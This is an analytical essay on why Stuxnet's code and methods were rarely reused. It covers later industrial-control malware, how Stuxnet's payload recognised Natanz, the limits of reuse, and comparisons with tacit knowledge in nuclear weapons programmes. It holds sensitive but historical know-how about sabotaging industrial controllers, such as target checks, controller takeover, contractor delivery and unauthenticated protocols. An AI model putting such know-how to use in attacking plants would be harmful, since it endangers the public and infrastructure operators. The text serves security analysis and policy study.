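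Users of BlackEnergy2, an existing criminal toolkit, added modules that attacked control-room software. A later version helped attackers get into three Ukrainian power distributors in 2015. That December, they cut power to about 225,000 customers by manually opening circuit breakers through the operators' own software. Stuxnet, by contrast, was built to run without anyone at the keyboard and without the operators noticing.

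In December 2016, Industroyer blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. ESET and Dragos, which published analyses the following June, found that it sent breakers ordinary commands in the electricity industry's standard protocols. Dragos compared it with Stuxnet because in both cases the programmers had written their knowledge of an industrial process into the malware. But the code was new, and an attacker who wants to open breakers has little use for a routine that overspeeds centrifuges. In 2022 the same group tried again in Ukraine with Industroyer2, which it had built from its own earlier source code, just as the makers of Duqu had reused theirs.

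Triton is arguably Stuxnet's closest technical successor. In 2017 attackers used it at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia against safety controllers, which shut a process down when readings become dangerous. Like Stuxnet at Natanz, Triton ran on an infected Windows computer that engineers used to program the controllers, loaded its own code onto them and tried to hide it. But the controllers were made by Schneider Electric, not Siemens, and the attackers had worked out the proprietary communication protocol themselves. They may have learned from Stuxnet, but the engineering computer is also the obvious way to reach a controller that has no keyboard.

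Pipedream, which US agencies and security companies disclosed in April 2022, was a set of modules for attacking controllers from several manufacturers, including Schneider Electric and Omron. Analysts found it before anyone had used it to cause damage. Langner deserves some credit for predicting that attackers would package control-system attacks as reusable modules. But Pipedream's makers wrote new code for other vendors' equipment rather than building from his example. The US companies that analysed it thought a state was behind it.

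The two cases of 2024 were much cruder. Fuxnet was named after Stuxnet, and the Ukrainian hackers who used it against a Moscow company that monitors underground utilities compared the two. Researchers at Claroty, an industrial security company, found that it disabled the devices that collect sensor readings and flooded the sensors with meaningless data. Apart from the name, it resembled ordinary destructive malware. In January 2024, FrostyGoop sent commands to heating controllers in Lviv, and more than 600 apartment buildings lost heating for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos, which described the malware that July, found that it used Modbus, a decades-old protocol that does not check who is sending commands.

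Attackers in 2025 often needed even less. In April hackers opened a valve at a dam in Norway and let water out for about four hours, apparently because the control panel had a weak password. In December attackers struck more than thirty wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant in Poland. Polish investigators reported in January 2026 that the attackers had damaged the firmware of devices at the farms, which cut communication with the grid operator, but the farms kept generating electricity. The attackers also used software that erases data. Neither attack used Stuxnet's code or its patient, hidden manipulation of a physical process.

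Langner was therefore largely right that cruder attacks on ordinary facilities would follow, but the attackers did not need Stuxnet as a blueprint. *In Defense of Stuxnet*, by the Washington cybersecurity scholar James Lewis, had offered a reason to expect this, because it described state-sponsored malicious activity online as already frequent and many countries' military capabilities as growing rapidly. On that view, some of these programs would have appeared even if the worm had never left Natanz. This cannot be settled from the record, because similar methods are only weak evidence that one attacker learned from another.

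### How far can the absence of copies be trusted?

A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none happened if nobody was likely to notice them, and an attack is much more likely to be noticed on a Windows computer than on a programmable logic controller (PLC). Kaspersky could report that its products blocked 702 million attempts to launch an exploit in 2016 because its software ran on millions of customers' computers. PLCs do not run antivirus software, and few plants have staff who could tell a manipulated controller from a faulty one.

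Attackers may have reused more than anyone has found, because malicious code can go unrecognized for years. Stuxnet's own overpressure routine was in VirusTotal from 2007, but nobody understood it for years. IRONGATE was there from 2014, and no antivirus product marked it as malicious, although Lee pointed out that one of its modules was named "scada.exe", after a common term for industrial monitoring systems. FireEye found it by luck, and Dan Scali, a colleague of the researchers, asked, "So what else is out there?" Three of the seven launchers that Kaspersky and Symantec had identified had no known program to go with them.

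Triton was discovered because it failed. The safety controllers shut the Saudi plant down in June 2017, but the shutdown was at first attributed to a mechanical fault. Investigators found the malware only after a second shutdown that August. If the code had run as the attackers presumably intended, the plant might have kept operating with its protection compromised and no one aware of it. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about incidents they do recognise, such as embarrassment or fear of lawsuits. When the German authorities reported damage at a steel mill after an intrusion, they did not name the mill or publish the malware.

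These gaps probably matter least for direct reuse of Stuxnet's code, which should be the easiest kind to recognise. Antivirus companies have had samples since 2010, and analysts routinely compare new malware with them. While studying Duqu, Kaspersky's researchers downloaded another file from a Chinese computer that had Duqu on it, and the file resembled Stuxnet so closely that they at first took it for Stuxnet. An unconnected attacker who altered the payload but kept much of the worm would probably have produced something just as recognisable, at least on the Windows computers it had to pass through.

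A terrorist group or an extortionist gains little from damage that everyone takes for an ordinary breakdown, so copies from these attackers, who worried Congress most, should have been the most visible. A government could more easily have adapted the code in secret, used it once against a plant with poor monitoring and never been caught. The record is therefore good evidence that copying did not become common, but much weaker evidence that it never happened. Reuse of Stuxnet's techniques is even harder to rule out, because investigators would have had no reason to compare newly written code with the original.

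### Rovner, Moore and Buchanan on blowback

In 2017, Joshua Rovner, a specialist in intelligence and strategy, and the computer scientist Tyler Moore tested a broader version of the same question by asking whether exposed state operations had harmed the internet as a whole. They examined how users, companies and governments had responded to Stuxnet and to Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency (NSA), and how quickly technical systems had recovered. They published their results in the Journal of Global Security Studies, and Rovner (2017) summarised them in *Are Cyber Weapons Too Dangerous to Use?* for the website War on the Rocks.

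They found surprisingly little damage. People went online in record numbers, companies kept investing, and most governments did not noticeably reduce their cooperation with the United States. China had suspended talks on cybersecurity, but Rovner was unsure whether either event was the cause. Cyberattacks had not become more frequent, more severe or longer-lasting. He concluded that officials need not avoid offensive operations for fear of extensive and lasting collateral damage, though he called the data "immature and incomplete" and said new kinds of attack might have different effects.

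Ben Buchanan, then a researcher at Harvard, replied on the same site two days later in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine* (2017). He welcomed the attempt to use data but warned that "incomplete numbers lie". He argued that Stuxnet was a poor case to generalise from, because its makers had taken unusual care to limit its effects and most government malware does not spread as a worm. He wrote that other operations had gone wrong, including an NSA espionage effort that reportedly cut off Syria's internet in 2012. He also thought Rovner had underrated the political reaction, because China had cited the NSA's activities when it withdrew from the talks and other countries had begun requiring companies to store data locally.

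His remaining objections concerned what an outsider can observe. Governments hide much of what they do in cyberspace, so outsiders cannot easily tell which action responds to which. Governments also break into foreign networks for defensive purposes, and the target may mistake the intrusion for preparation for an attack. Buchanan gave the example of the group that had published the NSA's hacking tools, including EternalBlue, which had since been used in two worldwide outbreaks. Outsiders could not tell whether that group was retaliating for something.

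Buchanan made the stronger case about blowback in general, since online sales of Christmas gifts, one of the activities Rovner mentioned, are a poor measure of what governments fear or plan. Their arguments about copying are closer in strength. Rovner found that attacks had not become more frequent or severe, which is evidence against a wave of Stuxnet-like sabotage, although one or two secret cases would have made no difference to his totals. Buchanan's point about the worm's safety checks explains why stray infections did so little harm, but not why nobody removed the checks and aimed the weapon at other targets. He also named no hidden copy of Stuxnet, and his complaint about incomplete data applies equally to anyone who assumes that such copies exist.

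## How much of Stuxnet worked only against one plant?

Stuxnet ran the safety checks that Buchanan credited with limiting the harm on its surroundings before it attacked. Anyone who wanted to aim it at another target would have had to remove them. A good part of the code that ran after them would still have been useless because it made sense only at Natanz, but experts disagreed about how much.

### How the payload recognised Natanz

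For the rotor-speed attack, Falliere and colleagues found that the worm first looked for one model of Siemens controller. It then read the controller's configuration data, which list the attached equipment. The controller had to communicate through a particular Siemens network module, and the list had to include at least 33 frequency converters from either of two makers, Fararo Paya in Tehran and Vacon in Finland. The worm carried a slightly different version of the attack for each make and used the one that matched the more common make.

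Another plant might have passed this test by coincidence, since water systems, gas pipelines and building ventilation also use frequency converters. Once on the controller, the code therefore monitored the motors and attacked only after the converters had reported speeds between 807 and 1,210 hertz for long enough. Ordinary industrial motors run at around 50 or 60 hertz. The monitoring took at least about 13 days before the first attack and about 27 days before each later one.

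The older overpressure routine was much more specific to its target. Engineers label every valve, pump and sensor in a plant, and the Siemens programming software stores those labels in a table. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* explains how the 2007 version read that table. For example, a valve labelled PV-A21-8-160 served centrifuge 160 in cascade 8 of module A21. The worm looked for devices in modules A21 to A28, with up to 18 cascades per module and 164 centrifuges in 15 stages per cascade. If enough devices matched, it loaded the attack and picked the six most valuable cascades. Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) says it is unclear why the attack spared the other twelve, but notes that an attack on this scale could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operator suspicious.

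The code was also written for a cascade of a particular shape, with two centrifuges in the stage at one end, 24 in the stage where gas enters and four at the other end. It isolated 110 of the 164 machines but not the 24 at the entry, because gas had to keep flowing in. Falliere and colleagues found that it waited until the six cascades had together run for more than 297 days, or one of them for more than 35 days. Langner (2011) says that he published the match between these numbers and the IR-1 cascade on 30 January 2011, and that Symantec printed some of the same data two weeks later without recognising the match.

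Because it was so precise, the overpressure attack would have stopped working within a few years even at Natanz. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, and Langner points out that either change would have disabled the attack.

Outside the plant it targeted, Stuxnet mostly did nothing. Schneier on Security explained in 2010 that a copy had no further effect on a computer without Siemens controller software. *Stuxnet Malware Mitigation (Update B)*, an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial systems, reported that Siemens had heard of 15 infections worldwide by 7 September 2010, none of which had harmed the equipment. Siemens had an interest in reassuring its customers and could count only the cases it knew of, but its report is consistent with how the code worked.

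One exception was the disabled overpressure routine in later versions, which had lost the part that checked the target. Falliere and colleagues found that it could write inactive code onto any controller of the right family. They also found that if the plant already used a data block with the same number, the worm might alter three bytes in it. This accidental change could have disrupted a plant that had nothing to do with uranium.

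### Langner's four categories

In his June 2011 article, Langner sorted Stuxnet's exploits into four categories and called all but one generic, meaning they had nothing to do with centrifuges. He thought an attacker could use the generic exploits against a power station, a chemical plant or an air traffic control system.

His Windows category contains the zero-day exploits, the stolen certificates and the method infected computers used to update one another. The exploits proved generic, but the certificates' place in this category is doubtful. Verisign, which had issued both certificates, revoked them in July 2010. The worm also contained signed driver files but not the secret keys needed to sign new ones, so altering a driver would have invalidated its signature.

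The Siemens exploits targeted the software that engineers use to program and monitor controllers. One used a default database password. Another replaced the library file through which the Windows computer talked to the controller, and a third hid code in project folders so that opening a project infected the computer. These exploits worked in any industry, but only at plants that used the Siemens products. Siemens patched one of the flaws in 2012, but there was still no patch against the replaced library file when Langner wrote again in November 2013.

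Langner worried most about the controller exploits. They let an attacker run rogue code ahead of the plant's own program, change the controller's built-in functions, and intercept sensor readings and give the program false ones. He argued that an attacker without insider knowledge could learn from them how to freeze a controller's program, which would leave valves and motors in whatever state they were in. He also wrote that someone who knew the plant could use the worm's method of taking over controllers for a precise attack, while someone who didn't could use it to cause random trouble.

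In his scheme, only the attacks on the physical process were specific to the target, and he described even those as only "mostly" specific. The code that wore out IR-1 rotors was useless against anything else, but it showed other attackers that changing a motor's speed could damage the machine it drove.

Langner added that the controller code ran only on the Siemens S7-300 and S7-400 series. An attacker targeting controllers from Allen-Bradley, a competing American brand, could copy the concepts but could not "simply copy the code". The code was therefore generic only in a limited sense. The Windows exploits worked on unpatched computers anywhere, while the Siemens and controller exploits worked in any industry, but only against Siemens products.

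In September 2010, Joe Weiss, a control-system security specialist, told Krebs on Security (2010) that the worm installed its Siemens payload only at the very end, so its makers could have substituted one for General Electric, Rockwell or any other controllers. This was probably true of the makers, who had the source code and a team of engineers. A stranger with the binary would have had to write the replacement payload from scratch, which is most of the work.

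### What a water plant would require

Suppose an attacker has the whole worm, including the source code a researcher reconstructed in 2026, and wants to damage a town's water treatment plant. How much of the worm is useful depends largely on who made the plant's controllers.

| Part of Stuxnet | Plant with the same Siemens controllers | Plant with another maker's controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Windows exploits | Work on unpatched computers | Work on unpatched computers |
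| Siemens software exploits | Work on the affected versions | Useless; the attacker needs another way in |
| Controller exploits | Much of the code could carry over | The ideas carry over; the code needs rewriting |
| Target recognition | Needs replacing with a description of this plant | Needs replacing with a description of this plant |
| Attack on the physical process | Needs new knowledge and new code | Needs new knowledge and new code |

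A competent programmer with readable source code could easily delete Stuxnet's target checks, since each is a comparison followed by a decision. But the payload also used those checks to identify the devices it was controlling. Without them, at a water plant, the rotor-speed routine would send centrifuge speeds in the formats of two makes of frequency converter that the plant may not own. The overpressure routine would look for 15 stages of centrifuges, which the plant doesn't have.

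To damage a water treatment plant, an attacker would have to learn what its controllers do, which conditions would cause damage, and how the automatic protections and the staff would respond. Stuxnet's code contains this kind of information about Natanz but not about water treatment.

An attacker could skip the plant-specific work and simply freeze the Siemens controllers, as Langner feared. The result might be serious, or the staff might switch to manual control and lose a few hours. The attacker could not predict which, so the attack would be of little use to someone who wanted a particular kind of damage.

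In April 2026 the British security company Darktrace described ZionSiphon, malware that seemed intended to disrupt Israeli desalination plants and alter their chlorine levels. Like Stuxnet, it looked for signs that it had reached the right place before acting. Dragos replied on 23 April that the malware did not work and posed no credible threat to any plant (The Hacker News, 2026).

According to Dragos' *ZionSiphon*, the program's location check was wrong, so it would not run without a small fix, and it would not have worked even with that fix. Every program name and folder it used to recognise a desalination plant was fictional, and so were the files in which it tried to change the chlorine settings. Jimmy Wylie, who wrote the assessment, thought a language model had generated them. He estimated that a working version would take months of research into desalination and the particular victim,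 and probably a break-in to collect the details.

ZionSiphon shows that it is easy to write a program structured like a targeted weapon but hard to give it correct information about a plant. But it is one case, and its author was evidently not very capable, so it is weak evidence of what a trained control engineer could do. If Langner is right that ordinary plants resemble one another, such an engineer would not need to guess at the equipment, but would still lack the plant's own settings. Falliere and colleagues thought Stuxnet's makers must have needed the design documents for Natanz because engineers configure each controller differently.

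### Did specificity prevent copying?

Stuxnet may have been built for a single plant, which would have left other attackers nothing to use beyond its Windows exploits. The record seems to support this, since only those exploits spread.

Langner wrote in 2013 that the attack was highly specific but its tactics and technology were not. He said that defenders who took comfort from its narrow target showed a "deficient capability for abstraction". In his view, the specificity prevented only literal copying, and anyone willing to write new code could reuse the methods.

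The controller exploits are the best test of these two readings because they were specific to Siemens equipment, not to Natanz. If the worm's narrow target fully explained the lack of reuse, attackers should have used these exploits against the many other plants with Siemens controllers, where much of the code would have worked. Some of the weaknesses stayed open for years. Yet no publicly known attack used the code there, so the worm's narrow target cannot be what stopped them.

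Langner's preferred reading also has a problem. If Stuxnet's methods were freely available and valuable, we would expect more borrowing than IRONGATE's simulator experiment and a few resemblances in programs such as Triton.

A likely explanation is that the controller exploits were of little use to either group that might have wanted them. Attackers who only wanted disruption had simpler ways to get it, as in the heating attack in Lviv. Attackers who wanted a specific kind of damage needed to understand the plant, and a team whose engineers could do that could probably write its own controller code. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi begin *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* by observing that people have described attacks on industrial control systems as "both easy and impossible". Both descriptions can be right, because disruption is fairly easy and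 controlled damage is very hard.

This explanation is a guess made after the fact, and it leaves out motives. But it implies that Stuxnet's specificity mattered mainly for the attacks on the centrifuges. Langner was right that the methods were available to other attackers, but he overestimated how much they would help those attackers.

### Could the makers have prevented reuse?

Stuxnet's makers tried to limit where it did harm and how far it spread. A copy on a USB stick, for example, deleted itself after infecting three computers. Neither precaution stopped strangers from reading the code. Designers can limit reuse by concealing how a weapon works, or by telling software companies about the flaws it exploits once the operation is over so that everyone can patch them, though this protects only those who install the patch.

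Stuxnet's makers encrypted its payload. *How to Hijack a Controller* (Langner, 2011) describes three encrypted sets of controller code that the worm decrypted and loaded only after it had recognised a matching target. But analysts who had never been to Natanz read all three, so the worm must have carried everything needed to decrypt them.

Gauss, the espionage program that shared Flame's design, locked its payload more securely. Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, published on Securelist in August 2012, describes the method. One of Gauss's modules built the decryption key from the victim's own computer instead of storing it in the file. It combined the name of a folder where installed programs are kept with an entry from the list of places where Windows looks for programs. It passed each combination 10,000 times through a hash function, which scrambles data in a way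 that is hard to reverse, and tried to unlock the payload only if the result matched a stored value.

Kaspersky tried millions of combinations without success and asked the public for help. Its researchers could tell that the folder's name began with an unusual character, perhaps an Arabic or Hebrew letter, and that the locked section was large enough to hold a Stuxnet-like attack on an industrial system. They could not tell what the section did. An outsider can delete Stuxnet's target checks, but can open the Gauss payload only by knowing or guessing a detail of a computer they have never seen.

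In *On Gauss* (2012), a post on his blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green guesses that the designers chose this method after "bitter experience with Stuxnet", whose payload researchers had quickly decompiled. The timing fits, because Gauss was in use in 2011. But Langner thinks Stuxnet's makers had become much less worried about discovery by 2009, so they may have known how to lock the payload properly and not bothered.

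Green also thought that somebody with fast graphics processors could eventually find the key by trying enough names. But finding the key might not identify the target, since Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky said in Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* that a decrypted payload would not directly show which system configuration the attackers were looking for.

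This kind of lock also has drawbacks for the attacker. If the victim renames one folder, the payload never decrypts. The lock also doesn't protect the exploits that deliver the payload, such as the one for the shortcut flaw that Gauss used. And the key can be rebuilt on the target's own computer, so a similar lock on Stuxnet might have kept the payload from the rest of the world but not from Iran.

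## What did an attacker need to know that the code did not say?

Analysts soon got past Stuxnet's encryption, but decrypting the controller code did not show them how the sabotage worked. Langner's team downloaded a copy once rumours spread that the worm attacked industrial equipment, and their analysis took three years. They first assumed that its two attacks ran at the same time, then that the simple rotor-speed attack came before the complicated overpressure attack, when in fact the overpressure attack came first. Some of the delay came from missing evidence, since antivirus companies recognised the older version as malware only in 2013. But Langner, a specialist in the equipment the worm attacked, also needed help from outside his field. In *Stuxnet und die Folgen* (2017), a later account in German, he thanks Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director of the IAEA, for correcting and adding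 details in *To Kill a Centrifuge*.

Analysts could learn the makers' decisions from the code, such as how fast to spin the rotors and for how long, but not the reasons for them. Anyone who wanted to attack a different kind of plant would have had to make new decisions of this kind.

### Secret facts, practical skill and organisation

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have from practice and have not fully written down. Most people can recognise a friend's face or ride a bicycle, but they could not write instructions that would let a stranger do the same. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who set out the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." The British sociologist Harry Collins argued that if a successful experiment depends partly on tacit skill, other scientists may fail to repeat it from the published description, and competence will spread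 mostly through personal contact.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 study, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy. A society can lose tacit knowledge if nobody practises it for a generation or two, even if all the documents survive.

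Much of what Stuxnet's code left out was not tacit in this sense. Some of it was secret facts about Natanz, such as which device operated which valve. An engineer could write these down, and a spy could steal the document. Some of it was practical skill, which people learn by running machines and a spy cannot steal in a file. An attacker also needed an organisation that could get hackers and process engineers to work together, an ability that no single member of the team has.

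Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, writes that engineers pass on much of the detailed knowledge needed to run an industrial control system without writing it down. She concludes that attackers must send human spies, which is expensive and risky. Her example is the methods and settings Iran used to control the pressure in its centrifuges. A missing method would delay an attacker much longer than a missing setting, because a setting is a number that one photograph or one bribed contractor could reveal, while a method may take months to learn even with a willing teacher.

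### What Stuxnet's makers knew

The overpressure attack depended heavily on secret facts. Each stage of the cascade had its own small pressure controller to operate its exhaust valve, so the main controllers that the worm infected did not operate the valves directly. The worm's makers had to know about these devices and find a way to mislead them. Langner thinks that they could not have learned enough by studying the network traffic and computer configurations at Natanz. He suggests that whoever supplied the information knew the plant in great detail.

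Some of these facts were less secret than they seemed. Langner assumed the plant's design was out of reach until he found that Iranian television had broadcast the control-room screens, which showed the layout of a cascade. A. Q. Khan had disclosed the centrifuges' normal speed in his 2004 confession. An outsider could therefore learn a good deal about the plant, although Langner knew what to look for from the worm's code, and its makers had no such guide.

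The rotors required more skill. Engineers had long known they were fragile, but it is harder to judge how much stress an IR-1 rotor will survive. If the makers wanted gradual wear, as Langner thinks, an attack that was too strong would have been as bad as one that was too weak. The code shows the higher speed the worm set, but even after three years Langner could not say whether one run at that speed would break the rotors. He thought it unlikely, because the worm used a different method a month later.

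Iran's difficulties suggest how much skill it takes to run centrifuges. It had bought designs and machines from Khan's network and had plenty of oil money, but took more than ten years to start producing low-enriched uranium, which Pakistan had managed in about two. Khan wrote in his confession that one had to be "extremely competent and expert" to assemble, balance and run the machines, and he pointed to Iran's 15 years without progress. He had good reason to play down the value of what he had sold, but Iran's production record supports his claim. Breaking centrifuges is easier than running them, but breaking them slowly, without anyone guessing why, takes some of the same skill.

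Stuxnet's makers also had to predict how the operators would react to odd readings. On the screens at Natanz, a grey dot marked each centrifuge that the protection system had shut off, and grey dots were so ordinary that two appear in an official photograph of President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008. A few extra failures would have looked like the usual trouble, whereas at a plant whose machines rarely break they might have started an investigation within days. Langner points out that somebody had already sabotaged Iran's programme by supplying it with faulty equipment, and he thinks it would have been foolish not to use the same experts for Stuxnet. If the makers did use them, they may have had years of experience with how Iranian engineers handled unexplained faults.

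In Langner's account, the attackers first look for a physical weakness in the plant, then for a control system they could use to exploit it, and only then start on the software. Process engineers therefore have to set the hackers' task.

Even Stuxnet's makers seem to have found this difficult. Langner thinks a small group of control-system specialists wrote the older version, and a wider circle that included Windows experts wrote the later one. The newcomers' exploits and stolen certificates helped the worm spread but made it much easier to notice than the older version, which had looked almost like an ordinary Siemens project. The code also contains nothing to coordinate the two attacks. Langner infers all this from the software, and nobody involved has confirmed it.

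### How hard was it to copy the atomic bomb?

Langner argued in 2011 that it took a genius to design the first nuclear bomb but "just a bunch of engineers" to copy it, and that the same would be true of Stuxnet. MacKenzie and Spinardi had already studied how states reproduced the bomb, using published histories of the weapons programmes and interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories.

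The physicists who built the first bomb also thought the engineering would be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because he thought it would be obvious how to put the bomb together once they had the plutonium. The first plan, in autumn 1942, was for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The basic idea of the bomb was in place by early 1943, and most of those people worked on practical problems such as casting metals, shaping explosives and building instruments. In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that technological skill had mattered as much as nuclear physics.

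Later programmes could start from the knowledge that a bomb was possible, and some had much more than that.

| Programme | What it had to start with | Began | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear physics | 1942 | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed description of the US bomb, from a spy | 1945 | 1949 |
| Britain | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | 1947 | 1952 |
| France | No known design to copy | 1955 | 1960 |
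| China | Soviet training and some shredded papers | About 1955 | 1964 |
| Iraq | Equipment and software bought abroad | Mid-1970s | None by 1991 |

The Soviet programme is the fairest test of Langner's claim because its scientists tried to copy the American bomb from documents alone. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had helped to design the bomb at Los Alamos, supplied a diagram and a description. When Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, requested 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that the information from Fuchs "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work".

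Britain had documents and more than twenty team members who had worked at Los Alamos. Those members wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. They could list the bomb's components but often did not know how to make them. By the start of 1952 more than 1,000 people were working on the weapon. The team did not produce an exact copy, because its leader, William Penney, changed the design in 1950 over a safety problem, and the team changed it again in 1951.

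Pakistan reportedly received the detailed design of a bomb that China had tested in 1966, and still took several years to master it. A US official said that having a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Iraq bought furnaces, high-speed cameras and computer programs from Western companies. By 1991 it had produced at least five designs, but none were practical. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that Iraq's main weakness was a lack of skilled people. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had also wrecked its reactor and forced it to take a harder route to fissile material.

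These cases count against the word "just" in Langner's claim, because copying took large organisations several years even when they had a working design. But his claim still holds in part. The first test in every foreign programme seems to have succeeded, and the Soviet Union, France and China succeeded without much personal contact with anyone who had built a bomb before. The need for tacit knowledge delayed these states but did not stop them, and MacKenzie and Spinardi compare it to friction.

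MacKenzie and Spinardi also admit that nobody can tell from the dates how long the design alone would have taken, because each country had to produce its own uranium or plutonium while it worked on it. Langner could therefore still be right that fissile material was the main barrier. The states in the table also wanted arsenals, and the study could not rule out an easier route to a single crude bomb. Some of the weapons designers were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a further reason to stress the importance of experience, but colleagues who supported a ban did not deny that experience mattered.

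A worm differs from a bomb in ways that both help and hurt Langner's comparison. A program can be copied exactly, so nobody needs a skilled machinist to reproduce Stuxnet. But unlike a bomb, which would destroy any city, a copy of Stuxnet would damage only Natanz, so a copycat with another target has to design something new, using Stuxnet as a guide.

Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, was in that position when it opened in September 1952. Its staff with security clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written, though the two laboratories were on bad terms. Livermore chose a different kind of design, and its first two tests, in March and April 1953, failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the tower under the bomb standing. Livermore had no successful test until March 1955. Its goals were ambitious, and a copycat content with crude damage would have an easier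 task, but its experience suggests that having all of another team's documents does not give a new team the same judgement.

### Is the missing knowledge for sale?

Perry Pederson, of Langner's consulting firm, rejects the idea that the need for process knowledge holds attackers back. Engineers may already share this knowledge, as he says they did with the Aurora vulnerability, a way of wrecking electricity generators that US government researchers demonstrated in 2007. Somebody can also build it into a point-and-click tool. He thinks everything an attacker needs, including detailed process knowledge, is available on the open market, so an attacker needs only motivation and money.

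This argument has considerable merit, especially if ordinary plants are as alike as Langner thinks. Power stations and chemical plants employ many engineers, who learn their trade from manuals and training courses as well as from colleagues. The plants also keep formal safety studies, which put experience of what could go wrong into writing. AI models can now explain such documents to people who have never worked in a plant.

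MacKenzie and Spinardi's own evidence supports part of the argument. They accept that some tacit knowledge becomes explicit over time, as people write it down or build it into machines. They also found that weapons programmes used skills from other industries. The nuclear power industry taught people to handle fissile material, and a Los Alamos scientist who worked on the bomb's explosives had worked on armour-piercing charges. There is far more of this related experience to draw on in control systems.

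Peterson (2013), in *SCADA Cyber Weapon*, calls Stuxnet's delivery mechanism "terribly over-designed" and says that it had greatly confused the discussion of who could create such a weapon. This is a good reason not to assume that every attack would cost as much as Stuxnet. But the delivery mechanism got the worm into the plant, and an attacker with a simpler one would still have needed to know how a rotor fails.

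Pederson weakens his own case when he writes that controlling a process for malicious ends takes knowledge "not taught in any hacker class". Hackers without that knowledge must find an engineer who has it and is willing to help wreck a plant, and then turn the engineer's advice into working code. Money helps, but Iraq had money and still lacked skilled people. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence, Dennis says a state that wants a nuclear weapon needs institutions able to manage a large project, as well as uranium and physicists. An attack on a water plant would need a much smaller organisation, but probably still more than a few hackers who know each other online.

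### How much does this explain?

Very few people can have known in 2009 the methods Stuxnet used to take over a controller. By the end of 2013, a patient programmer with a Siemens controller to practise on could have learned most of them from Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* and Langner's study. IRONGATE's author apparently learned one, though only well enough to use it in a simulator. A lack of knowledge therefore doesn't explain well why nobody reused the controller code.

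Missing knowledge of the target plant better explains the lack of precise, hidden damage, because the published analyses do not explain how to choose the right numbers for another plant. ZionSiphon's author lacked even basic facts about desalination plants, so the program failed for a more basic reason than lack of skill. Triton's makers were far more capable, but the plant they attacked shut down twice. The cause may have been a simple programming error, or the kind of mistake people make when they have not worked with a running plant.

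For governments, even this explanation has weakened with time. Sixteen years have passed since Stuxnet became public, longer than any country in the table took to test a bomb. A government that badly wanted this kind of weapon could have hired engineers and let them practise. Industroyer and Triton suggest that some states did roughly that, with teams that wrote new code.

The explanation is stronger for terrorists and other small groups, which lack the engineers and the time. But the nuclear record cannot confirm it, because MacKenzie and Spinardi studied only states and a national laboratory. Nobody has publicly described a group that tried to adapt Stuxnet's payload and gave up for lack of skill, so we can't tell whether any group failed this way or none ever tried.

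## What did the operation need besides code and skill?

Hiring the right engineers would not have been enough to repeat Stuxnet. Its makers also had to keep watching the plant, test the weapon, get it inside and run it for years. All of this cost money, and only a government could have done some of it. But a copycat with a cruder aim might have avoided much of this, so expense alone doesn't explain the lack of copies.

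### From spying to staffing

Stuxnet's makers needed information about Natanz that was both detailed and current. Langner thinks the overpressure attack fitted the plant so closely that one small oversight could have made it ineffective, or crashed a program and alerted the Iranian engineers. Plants change, so an attacker has to keep spying until the attack begins. The strategist Colin Gray, quoted in Huntley and Shives's *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace*, considers up-to-date intelligence essential to any successful cyber offence. In *The Economics of Cyberwar*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes that poorer attackers would find it expensive to maintain a long-term presence in a target's networks.

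Testing was probably the hardest requirement for anyone but a state, if Langner is right that the makers needed a test bed (a working copy of the target) with a full cascade and real uranium gas. The New York Times reported in January 2011 that Israel had tested the worm, which supports the idea of a test bed but doesn't confirm Langner's details. A copycat with another target would need different equipment, and its price would depend on the physical process. IRONGATE's author used a Siemens controller simulator, which was enough to check the software but couldn't show how a real pump fails.

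The makers also needed a way into the plant, and their method seems to have changed. Somebody had to install the older version on an engineer's computer by hand, or pass on a USB stick with an infected Siemens project file. The 2009 version spread by itself, and Langner suggests this was because the makers had lost their direct access, or because outside firms they could not reach had installed the system that set the rotor speeds. The 2009 version infected contractors' computers, which were easier targets than the plant's, and the contractors carried it inside.

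According to Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* (2024), the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant later concluded after a two-year investigation that a Dutch spy, Erik van Sabben, had released the malware into Iran's nuclear infrastructure. This account and the one involving contractors could both be right, since a spy could have delivered the version that needed hand delivery and contractors could have brought in its successor.

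Getting in through contractors would be the easiest part of the operation to imitate. Langner points out that nearly every industrial plant depends on contractors, and that many are good engineers with poor computer security. But an attacker who wants one particular plant has to find the firms that serve it and wait for someone to bring the right laptop inside.

The 2009 version also needed stolen certificates, because newer versions of Windows would otherwise have rejected its drivers. Langner places the Windows experts who joined the project for this version in Maryland, where the US National Security Agency (NSA) is based.

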